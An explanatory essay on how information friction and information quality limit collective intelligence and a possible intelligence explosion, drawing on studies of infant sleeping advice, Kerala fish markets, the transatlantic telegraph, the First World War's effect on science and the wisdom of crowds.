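# Information friction and information quality as limits on the growth of collective intelligence

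## Networks of minds, collective intelligence and the idea of an intelligence explosion

A network of minds consists of people, AI systems or both that learn from one another. Most of what any member knows came from somebody else, so the network's progress depends on how knowledge travels as well as on how clever its members are. Information friction is anything that makes it harder, slower or impossible for one mind to find, receive, understand or use what another knows. Information quality is how accurate, relevant and checkable a piece of information is for its user, and how much it adds to what the user has from other sources. Both matter for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because AI systems build better successors, which do the same. A system that builds its successor still has to learn from other systems, people and tests, and friction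 or bad information can slow that learning.

The history of advice on how babies should sleep illustrates both information friction and poor information quality. Until the mid-1950s, baby-care books in Britain favoured the back or the side. Benjamin Spock, the American author of the best-known baby-care book, recommended the back in his 1955 edition and the front in 1956, later explaining that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Many authors repeated this argument, though nobody had tested it. Meanwhile, researchers in London compared babies who had died suddenly without a known cause with living babies of the same age and district. Of those who died, 25 per cent had lain on their fronts, compared with 11 per cent of the others. In a 1970 study in Northern Ireland, few babies slept on their fronts, but 35 per cent of the living babies slept on their backs, compared with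 only 11 per cent of those who died.

Nobody combined the two results on infant sleeping position at the time. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, did so 35 years later and found that the odds of front rather than back sleeping were about three times as high among the babies who died. Other investigators gathered data on sleeping position during the 1970s and early 1980s but published nothing until 1986 or later. The first overview of the studies came out in 1988, and books recommended front sleeping until that year. After campaigns against front sleeping in the early 1990s, sudden infant deaths fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that there were 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, a crude figure that assumes the rate would otherwise have been the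 same as in the year after the campaign.

The evidence available in 1970 was limited. The pooled estimate rests on two small studies, and its margin of error runs from almost no effect to a sevenfold one. Comparing the front with all other positions did not give a statistically significant result until 1986. The London figures for back, side and front were not published until 1972, and only as a histogram; the reviewers got the exact numbers from the study's author. But the 1965 paper did give the direction of the effect, according to *Sleeping Position* (2026), a research summary by the Lullaby Trust, a British charity. A diligent reader in 1970 could therefore have known enough to worry and to ask for more data.

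Friction explains only part of the delay, because some of the information that got through was poor. The Northern Ireland researcher doubted his own result, which held for the baby's usual position but not for the position in which the parents found it. There was also a bias that nobody could have detected from a single study. Families at low risk tend to follow health advice, so they put babies to sleep on their fronts while the books recommended it, and their low risk hid part of the harm. The pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones.

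In this case the truth eventually spread, but the delay lasted many years and caused many deaths. Do friction and poor information quality only delay progress like this, or can they also limit how fast it can go, however able the minds in the network become?

### Nodes, ties and density

A researcher in London, a researcher in Belfast, the author of a baby book, a health visitor and a parent can form a network in which each person is a node. A tie is a channel through which two of them learn from each other, such as a conversation, an exchange of letters or a journal that both read. If the nodes are AI systems, the ties may be messages or shared files. Five people form ten pairs, and the density of the network is the share of those pairs that have a tie.

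With all ten ties, the density is 1, and anything one person learns can reach the others in one step. If the five are linked in a line instead, there are four ties, so the density is 0.4, and a finding from London takes four steps to reach the parent, with a chance of delay or distortion at each. If the four ties instead connect the health visitor to each of the others, the density is still 0.4, but no message needs more than two steps. However, every message between the others must then pass through the health visitor. Density alone therefore does not determine how quickly knowledge spreads.

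Full density, with everyone tied to everyone else, also soon becomes impractical as a network grows, because ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. In 1970, nobody in the cot-death network was tied to both researchers and had a reason to add up their numbers. Systematic reviews combine results in this way, and Gilbert and colleagues think that routine reviews would have revealed the danger at least 15 years sooner.

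### When a group is more intelligent than its members

Five well-connected people will not necessarily do better than one. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, and it shows most clearly when the group beats its best member. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this exactly. The group, using whatever way of interacting it has, must score higher on a task than its highest-scoring member does alone.

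Suppose five people would score 7, 6, 5, 5 and 4 alone on a ten-question quiz, an average of 5.4. If they confer and score 6, they beat the average but do worse than their strongest member would have done alone. A score of 8 would pass the stricter test of beating the strongest member. To reach it, the others have to supply answers that the strongest member lacks or catch that member's mistakes, and the group has to recognise good answers. Li and colleagues point out that agents that never read each other's work are only a collection of separate agents. They studied MoltBook, a social platform for more than two million AI agents, which failed the test largely because few of the agents replied to one another. The test doesn't account for the total time spent, however. Five people who confer for an hour do five hours of work, so it may be fairer to compare them with the best member working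 for five hours.

The best-known research on collective intelligence is *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, in which Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups, like individuals, have a general ability across tasks. They did not measure information friction or quality. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise that tendency in a single number, the general factor. The researchers put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave each group a series of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments. Groups that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others. In the first of the two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores and the next factor for 18 per cent; in the second, the figures were 44 and 20.

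A group's score on this factor then predicted how well it did on a further task. For groups of three playing checkers against a computer, the correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the members' average intelligence and their group's performance was 0.18, which could be due to chance. Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) and with the intelligence of the highest-scoring member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, measured only in the groups that wore recording badges). These correlations do not establish that sharing the conversation more equally would make a group more intelligent. They also do not show that any group beat its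 best member, since a group can do consistently well across tasks and still do worse than one member would alone.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed the data and disputed that a general factor exists. They argued that the factor correlates too weakly with some of the tasks, and that differences in members' effort and ability may have inflated the correlations. The first study's figures give some support to the objection about weak correlations. The factor correlates at 0.86 with group reasoning puzzles and 0.80 with a typing task, but at only 0.42 with moral reasoning and 0.38 with brainstorming. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Crede names leadership, communication and decision-making skill as separate influences that a single number cannot represent. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018),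 in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread the evidence and that the data do not support the claim of inflated correlations, but they agreed that the measures needed work.

The latest study moves partway towards the critics' position. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and 5,279 people, and found strong support for a layered model with three factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Woolley is a party to the dispute, so this is not an independent assessment. The best-member test does not depend on who is right, because it applies to one task at a time and needs no general factor.

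### Good's argument

The idea that machine intelligence might explode goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a lecture for IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, suggested that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to design a better one. He expected a very short passage from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. The version that later writers discuss is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In plain steps it goes like this:

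1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. People designed this machine, so it can design a better one than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer still, and the previous step applies again.
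5. Machine intelligence climbs from one generation to the next and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The second half of step 3 comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who also identified the assumption the argument depends on. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it fails, a 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation would still improve on the last, but the series would never get more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

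Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he leans towards the thesis. In his view, Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. One case is weak evidence, and Turing worked on a problem that other mathematicians had posed, with tools that others had made, so some of the design ability belonged to the network. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that every intelligence explosion so far has been social. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort, and any one component that is hard to speed up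 can hold back all the rest.

### Ceilings, speed limits and delays

These objections variously imply a ceiling, a speed limit or a delay. A ceiling is the highest level a system can ever reach. With Chalmers's shrinking gains, it is 21 per cent above the starting level. Under a speed limit, the level can rise for ever, but only so fast. A delay postpones growth without otherwise changing it.

Chalmers quotes an illustration that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. In it, AI designers double the speed of computers in two years. Running at twice the speed, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the pattern held for ever. The table compares it with linear growth, which adds the same amount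 in each period, and exponential growth, which multiplies by the same factor in each period. Every path starts at level 1, and the entries show how many years each takes to reach a given level. The last two columns add three months of friction to the singular path, one column only once and the other in every round.

| Level | Linear (adds 1 every two years) | Exponential (doubles every two years) | Singular (each doubling takes half as long as the last) | Singular, one delay of three months | Singular, three months added to every doubling |
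|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 3.75 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 20 | just under 4 | just under 4.25 | about 6.5 |
| about 1 million | about 2 million | 40 | just under 4 | just under 4.25 | about 9 |

The single three-month delay hardly matters, since it only moves the explosion from year 4 to year 4.25. A three-month delay in every round changes the kind of growth. However fast the designers become, each doubling takes at least three months, so growth settles at a little under sixteenfold a year and the level stays finite at every date. Growth is still very fast under this limit, with the level passing a million in year 9, against year 40 on the exponential path. For comparison, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that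 the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together.

Much then depends on whether better systems also reduce the friction. If the three months halved in every round along with the rest of the work, the delays would add up to half a year. The explosion would arrive at year 4.5, so friction would postpone it without limiting the speed of progress. The same distinction applies to the cot-death case. The late arrival of one result was a delay, but if each discovery had to build on the one before and each took eighteen years to get through, discoveries could not have come less than eighteen years apart, however talented the researchers were.

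Chalmers grants that growth cannot physically follow the table's singular column forever. Genewein and colleagues write that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before the singular date, which produces an S-shaped curve. They add that the point at which this happens is unknown for AI research carried out by AI. Early measurements will not reveal that point either, because the linear, exponential and singular paths in the table are all at level 2 after two years.

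## Information friction: what slows knowledge on its way between minds

Friction slows the spread of knowledge that someone already has. It differs from ignorance, where nobody has the knowledge, and from noise, where a message gets through but is wrong. Whether friction limits the speed of progress or only delays it depends on where the friction comes from.

The history of cot death contains ignorance, noise and friction. Nobody had tested Spock's argument about choking, and better communication could not have supplied the test. The argument was wrong, yet it passed from book to book with hardly any friction. Researchers in London and Belfast each held part of the evidence against it but had no channel for combining it. Ignorance calls for an experiment, noise for checking and friction for a better channel. One can also cause another, as when friction left everyone ignorant of the two studies'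 combined result.

### Where knowledge gets stuck

Before people can learn from a source, they have to find it. In 1969, Jeffrey Travers and Stanley Milgram published an experiment in which people tried to get a letter to a stranger by passing it from one acquaintance to the next. The experiment is famous for the idea that about six steps separate any two people, but Ghosh and Rosenkopf (2015) point out in *Shrouded in Structure*, a critique of network research, that 78 per cent of the letters never arrived. They also describe an experiment inside a company, where employees on the margins of the firm's network began their searches by asking equally marginal colleagues, who were little help in reaching information that better-connected staff had close at hand.

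After someone finds a source, distance can delay the knowledge on its way to them, and a narrow channel limits how much can travel and in what form. The telegraph was fast but carried only words. In *Spinning the Web*, Juhász and Steinwender found that a telegraph connection in the nineteenth-century cotton industry increased trade in intermediate goods, which other manufacturers process further, more than trade in finished ones. They attribute the difference to how well words could specify the product. A buyer could order yarn by its thickness in a short message, but a printed pattern was much harder to describe by telegram. People can be narrow channels too, because all the messages that pass through one person compete for that person's attention.

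A message can also arrive intact and still be of no use to its recipient. Some knowledge, such as a baker's feel for when dough has had enough kneading, is tacit, which means that its holder cannot fully put it into words. Tacit knowledge is one kind of what the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel calls sticky information, which is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place (*"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, 1994). If a problem needs sticky information from only one site, people will solve it there, other things being equal. The commentary in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* gives the example of users, who know far more about their own needs than manufacturers do and so have a cost advantage in many innovations. Stickiness therefore affects where work happens as well as how fast it goes. When a problem needs sticky information from two sites, either the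 work goes back and forth between them or somebody pays to make the information easier to move.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, look at the same difficulty from the recipient's side. They define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argue that this depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A firm with no background in a field may fail to see that a published result matters, even if it is free to read. Faster communication does little to help, because the firm still lacks the years of earlier learning. Copies of one AI system start with identical training, so this friction should be smaller between them than between two firms, although whatever one copy learns during a task still has to reach the others.

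Some holders of knowledge don't want to share it. Where patents give weak protection, firms often rely on secrecy, since a patent requires them to publish the invention. Ghosh and Rosenkopf also note that powerful firms can use lopsided deals to take knowledge from weaker partners, which gives those partners a reason to look elsewhere. Members with many ties are well placed to withhold knowledge, and one simulation that Ghosh and Rosenkopf cite models how such hubs may "forget, lie, and play favorites". Recipients can be unwilling too, because they may distrust the source or wait for a second one to confirm the news before they act on it.

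### What a chain of people loses

Much research on networks leaves these obstacles out. According to Ghosh and Rosenkopf, researchers first showed that knowledge passes between two firms with a direct tie, and later work assumed, often without saying so, that it also travels along paths of several ties. A popular example is the small-world network, in which a few shortcuts link tightly connected clusters, so that any two members are only a few steps apart. Such a network spreads knowledge efficiently only if the people at the shortcuts pass on what they learn. They might forget it, think it irrelevant to the next person, or prefer to keep it from them.

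Suppose each step succeeds four times out of five. In the line of five people from the cot-death example, a finding from London must pass through four steps to reach the parent, so its chance of arriving is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If all messages instead go through the health visitor, there are two steps and the chance is 64 per cent. With a direct tie it is 80 per cent. If no step ever failed, the finding would always arrive, and the three networks would differ only in how long it took.

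In a large network, loss can determine whether knowledge spreads widely. Suppose everyone who learns something tells three people who have not heard it, and each listener takes it in with probability p. Each person then passes it to 3p others on average, so the expected number of people who learn it at step k is (3p)^k. If p is 0.5, this number grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 at the tenth. If p is 0.3, it shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10 people including the source, even if the network has millions of members.

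Patent citations give a rough idea of the real losses. A study by Jasjit Singh (2005) treated two patents as tied if they shared an inventor. Ghosh and Rosenkopf report that in that study, patents with a direct tie were 4 times as likely to cite each other as unrelated patents. The figure was 3.2 times at two steps and 2.7 at three, but patents further apart were only 4 per cent more likely to cite each other than unrelated ones. The extra likelihood falls by about a quarter from one step to two, and again from two to three, then almost vanishes. Some of the citing at short distances may not reflect knowledge passing along the ties, because inventors who work together tend to work on similar things. The drop was sharper in a 2012 study of seven online services, where nearly 90 per cent of the chains along which something spread ended after a single step.

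Counting a whole organisation as one node hides the steps that knowledge takes inside it. If one firm tells a second and the second tells a third, the knowledge may have to pass between several people inside the second firm. When firms hired an inventor from elsewhere, their use of that inventor's earlier inventions rose by 219 per cent on average, but almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own work, not from their new colleagues. Ghosh and Rosenkopf suggest that uncounted friction may help explain why studies disagree about whether small-world networks make their members more innovative, but they collect other people's results and do not estimate friction themselves. They also accept that some friction is useful, because it protects people from too much information.

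### Faster news in two markets

To measure the effects of friction, researchers look for events that suddenly removed it for reasons unrelated to the outcome they want to study. The arrival of mobile phones in Kerala, in south-west India, is a well-known example. Before that, sardine fishermen at sea could not find out the prices in markets along the coast, and they had time to visit only one market before it closed. Nearly all sold at their home port. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers at two markets within fifteen kilometres were about to go home without any fish.

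Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed 300 fishing units from 15 markets every Tuesday between September 1996 and May 2001. During that time, phone companies extended their coverage along the coast in stages, and the signal reached most of the fishing grounds. Jensen compared areas that had phones with areas that did not yet have them. The table shows how much prices varied between the five markets in each area, measured as the standard deviation as a percentage of the average price.

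| Area | Before any phones | Phones in the first area | Phones in the first and second | Phones in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, phones from January 1997 | 68 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Second, phones from July 1998 | 62 | 55 | 12 | 8 |
| Third, phones from May 2000 | 69 | 57 | 54 | 14 |

In each area, the spread dropped to 12 to 14 per cent in the period when phones arrived. About a third of the fishermen began to sell outside their home market, which none had done before. The share who could not sell their catch fell from 5 to 8 per cent to zero. On average, fishermen's profits rose by 8 per cent and the price consumers paid fell by 4 per cent.

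The amount of fish caught did not change. In interviews, Jensen found no evidence that fishermen also used their phones to tell one another where the fish were. Those with a good catch have a reason to lie about where they found it, and others would find it hard to check. The phones made it easier to communicate over distance but did not make fishermen willing to share this information. Jensen cannot rule out that something else changed in each area just as phones arrived, but that would have had to happen three separate times. Critics have disputed the study's methods and its conclusions about welfare, and some other research has contradicted it.

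The transatlantic telegraph was a larger change over a longer distance. In the 1860s, merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to the mills. They had to guess what the price would be when the ship arrived, and their latest news from Liverpool had come by steamship. On 28 July 1866, after almost ten years of failed attempts, engineers got a lasting cable to work, and the average age of the news fell from 10 days to 1.3. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected daily prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers for the year before and the year after the cable.

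The average gap between the Liverpool and New York prices fell by 35 per cent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell by 93 per cent. Average exports rose by more than a third. The American Civil War had ended only the year before, which could distort a simple comparison of the two years, so Steinwender took account of transport costs and the supply of cotton, and excluded a month when the threat of war in Europe had stopped exports. A further test used occasional cable breakdowns and differences in steamship speed caused by the weather. Within each year, the price gap also varied more when news was older, so a general change between the years is unlikely to explain the result. The estimated benefit was 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a margin of error from 4 to 13 per cent. About three-quarters came from sending cotton at better times, and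 the rest from sending more.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

Both market studies concern prices, which are easy to put into words and use. Scientific knowledge is harder to pass on, and the First World War provides an experiment in which friction rose instead of falling. The war divided the main scientific nations into the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from the Central Powers until 1926.

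In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the dates that Harvard librarians stamped on incoming journals to measure how the First World War delayed their arrival. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry arrived about 26 days after publication. By 1917 the delay was about 500 days, and between 1921 and 1923 it was still about 100. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. There were 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

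After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of research from home. Lack of access is a more likely cause than scientists refusing out of hostility to cite papers they knew of, because citations to enemy papers from before the war did not drop in the same way. In papers from neutral countries, citations to research from the warring sides did not fall either.

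To find out whether the loss of access reduced output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the best research from enemy countries with fields that had relied on research from home. Before the war, 32 per cent of citations to leading research in American biochemistry went to countries that became enemies, mostly Germany, compared with 6 per cent in American biology. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than if they had kept pace with the biologists. The chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel Prize nomination fell to nearly zero for scientists in the most dependent fields.

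The war disrupted science in many other ways, and the researchers tried to separate these from the loss of knowledge. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allowed for differences in war deaths between countries. Obituaries showed no unusual death rate among the scientists in question. However, scientists who had relied on research from foreign allies also lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy, and on the main measure the difference could be due to chance. Isolation from abroad in general may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of being cut off from the enemy.

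Losing access to the most-cited 1 per cent of papers did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent. In absolute terms, output also fell 5 to 15 times as much among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half. The more productive scientists had more output to lose, but the result suggests that ability does not protect people from friction. Good scientists make more use of frontier research, so their output falls more when they lose access to it.

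### A single gain or faster growth?

Lower friction led to better use of fish and cotton, and higher friction reduced scientific output. Whether friction limits growth depends on whether removing it brings a single gain or a lasting rise in the growth rate. Suppose that output grows by 3 per cent a year. A single gain of 8 per cent puts output less than three years ahead of its previous path, and it stays that far ahead. If growth instead rises to 3.5 per cent, output is only 1 per cent higher after two years but 27 per cent higher after fifty, and the gap keeps widening. A two-year study can easily detect the single gain but would almost certainly miss the faster growth.

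The gains in the market cases seem to be one-time. In the first area of Kerala to get phones, the price spread fell from 68 per cent to 14, then only to 7 over the next three years or so. Once the price difference between two markets is no larger than the cost of carrying fish between them, nobody gains by moving more fish, and waste cannot fall below zero. Jensen mentions evidence from whole countries that communication technology promotes economic growth, but the fish markets show no sign of continued acceleration.

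Steinwender estimates that imperfect information about demand cost the cotton trade about £838,000 a year before the telegraph and £109,000 after it, a fall of 87 per cent. The remaining loss equalled about 1.3 per cent of the value of exports, so by this estimate, which is a lower bound, even merchants with perfect foresight of demand would have gained little more. The telegraph may also have had slower effects that a two-year study does not capture. Merchants began trading cotton futures, which fix a price for later delivery, in 1868 or 1869. In the five years after the cable opened, Liverpool's relative stocks of cotton were about half what they had been, which saved storage costs. Some historians also argue that the telegraph helped production techniques spread between countries, which could affect growth itself but is not included in Steinwender's figure.

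Science differs from selling fish in that one paper's result can be the next paper's starting point, so a delay can recur at every step. Suppose a researcher takes two years to turn one result into the next, and each result has to arrive by post from abroad before the following step can start. With the pre-war delay of 26 days, 4.8 steps fit into ten years. With the 500-day delay of 1917, only 3 fit, so progress is nearly 40 per cent slower for as long as the delay lasts.

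The same arithmetic limits the gain from removing friction. Eliminating the last 26 days would make progress less than 4 per cent faster, because the two years of research would remain. In this example, reducing friction permanently raises the growth rate, but the time the research takes limits the increase. Delay also slows real research less than it does in the example, because scientists can work on something else while they wait.

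The wartime record is consistent with a lasting effect but does not establish one. By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, yet by 1930 the scientists who had lost access to them had still not caught up with the comparison group. If slow delivery had been the only problem, they should have begun to recover soon after it improved. They may have lost contacts or abandoned lines of work that were hard to restart. But the data end in 1930 and compare one group of scientists with another, so they cannot show whether science as a whole grew more slowly permanently.

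Evidence on more recent reductions in friction leaves the same question open. Iaria and colleagues cite two studies from 2016. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaule found that cheaper travel led to more collaboration between scientists in different cities. Bryan and Ozcan found that inventors cited biomedical research more often because of a US National Institutes of Health rule requiring open access to the research it funds. More collaboration and more citations are signs that knowledge is moving, but they do not measure the growth rate of discovery.

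Better transport and the internet have also changed which kind of friction matters most. Iaria and colleagues think the main obstacle to access today is working out which of the millions of papers published every year are at the frontier. If missing the top 1 per cent of papers does the most harm, as it did after 1914, a scientist with instant access to every journal can still lose a great deal by reading the wrong ones. Faster connections do not help scientists choose what to read, and the choice gets harder as more papers are published.

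## Information quality: accuracy, independence and loss in transmission

To choose what to read, people have to judge the quality of information before spending time on it. Quality has four parts, all of which depend on the user. Accurate information is true, or close enough to the truth for the user's purpose. Independent information adds to what the user has from other sources. Relevant information bears on a problem the user faces. Checkable information is easy enough for the user to verify.

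Any of the four parts of information quality can fail while the other three hold. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) reports that the stock market lost $130 billion in value after a false tweet claimed that an explosion had injured Barack Obama. The claim was new to its readers, relevant to investors and could be checked with a call to the White House, but it was wrong. Independence fails when a doctor reads two accurate, useful and well-documented articles about a drug, but both describe the same trial, so the second adds nothing. Relevance fails when a Kerala fisherman phones a market 200 kilometres away and gets a correct price that he did not know and can confirm with another call, but he cannot get there before the market closes.

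When a fisherman honestly tells another where the fish are, the tip is true, new and valuable, but hard to check. The listener cannot tell it from a lie without sailing there, which uses the time and fuel that the tip could have saved. A listener who expects lies will therefore ignore it.

### How errors build up

Information can also lose quality as it passes from person to person. Suppose Ann sees an accident and describes it to Ben, who has no other source and describes it to Chris. The data processing inequality implies that Chris cannot learn more about the accident from Ben than Ben learned from Ann. Ben can summarise or translate her account, which may make it easier to use, but he cannot add information about the accident, and his mistakes can only remove some. Similarly, repeating Benjamin Spock's argument that babies sleeping on their backs might choke added no support for it. The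 theorem no longer applies if Ben has his own evidence. If he saw the damaged cars, he can correct Ann's account, and Chris may end up better informed than Ben was after talking to her.

Errors accumulate as a message passes along a chain of people. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each person who relays it reverses it by mistake 5 per cent of the time, at random. After one relay, the message is right 95 per cent of the time. After two, it is right if both people passed it on correctly (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025) or if the second mistake undid the first (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), for a total of 90.5 per cent. Each relay cuts the message's advantage over a coin toss by a tenth, so the chance that it is right after n relays is ½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ.

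| Relays | Chance that the message is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90.5% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 56% |

After ten relays, the message is right about 67 per cent of the time, but it has lost most of its information. A perfectly reliable yes or no carries one bit, the standard unit of information. After one relay, 0.71 bits are left, and after ten only 0.09.

The tenth person hears a clear yes or no and cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong, whereas someone whose message gets lost at least knows that nothing has arrived. Sending the answer down three separate chains of ten people and taking the majority at the end raises the chance of a correct answer only to 75 per cent. The same thirty messages raise it to 93 per cent if people correct errors at each relay, with each person giving the answer three times and the next person taking the majority.

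This works only if the errors are random. Someone who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer three times, so the repetition adds nothing.

### Why a hundred opinions can be worth nine

The same problem affects groups that pool their opinions. Suppose N people each estimate a quantity, such as the height of a tower, and the group takes the average. Each person's error is zero on average and has the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

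1. The variance of the group's average is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the errors, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ².
2. The variance of the average is therefore σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.
3. If n people make independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. This is the usual explanation of the wisdom of crowds, which *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) takes as its starting point.
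4. The effective number is the n that makes the two variances equal, which is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The table gives the effective number for groups of different sizes.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 people's estimates is about as accurate as averaging nine independent ones, and no group, however large, can do better than ten independent estimates. A tenth of the variance in their errors comes from something they all share, such as a misleading textbook. Averaging cancels the errors people make separately, but the shared part remains however many people join. Doubling the group from 100 to 200 raises the effective number of independent members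 only from 9.2 to 9.6, whereas halving the correlation in the group of 100 raises it to 16.8.

This is a ceiling on what a group can gain by averaging, and faster communication does not raise it. The formula assumes that members are equally able and that every pair has the same correlation. In a real group, a few members with unusual sources may contribute more than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out bias, an error in the same direction that everyone makes every time, which averaging cannot reduce. Copies of one AI system probably have both correlated errors and shared bias, because identical training tends to make their errors alike.

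### When people see one another's estimates

Errors can also become correlated because people influence one another, and at the extreme people ignore their own evidence and copy others. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how much damage a mild form of influence does. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of twelve answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, and answered each question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and no one else's answers for the other two. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

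There were 198 murders, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, and got 174. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by 12 to 55 per cent, so the crowd had a shared bias from the start.

When people saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Its centrality among the twelve estimates, scored from 0 to 6, was about one point lower than without influence. Participants who saw others' answers nevertheless became more confident than those who did not.

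In a letter, Farrell objected that exchanging information had made individuals more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed but said this was to be expected. Under the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a group's average estimate always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, so the group's squared error is 1, which is the members' average squared error of 15 minus a variance of 14. After exchanging information, they guess 10.5, 11 and 11.5. The members' average squared error has dropped to about 1.2, but the group's is still 1, and the truth is now outside the range of their estimates.

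Whether the exchange did harm therefore depends on who uses the estimates. Each of the three people is better off acting on their new guess than their old one, but a government that consults all three is worse off, because their guesses now agree closely on a range that excludes the truth.

The harm in the experiment was less severe on easier questions and among people who were more confident in their answers. The collective error even fell slightly when participants saw the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this happened because the ordinary average was too high and the typical guess was too low, so seeing the average pulled people's guesses up towards the truth.

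Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) presented a stronger challenge in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They concluded from theory and experiments that influence reliably improves a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. In their *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017), they explain that the average can improve if the more accurate people give more weight to their own estimates. These people then revise their estimates less than others do, so the group's average shifts towards them.

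Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain why results conflict. The best network structure depends on how the first guesses are distributed. If a few guesses are wildly high, as in Zurich, they distort a simple average. A network that gives one person extra influence then tends to do better, because that person is unlikely to have made one of the wild guesses. If the first guesses are spread evenly around their average, equal influence works better. So influence does not always harm crowds, nor is independence always best.

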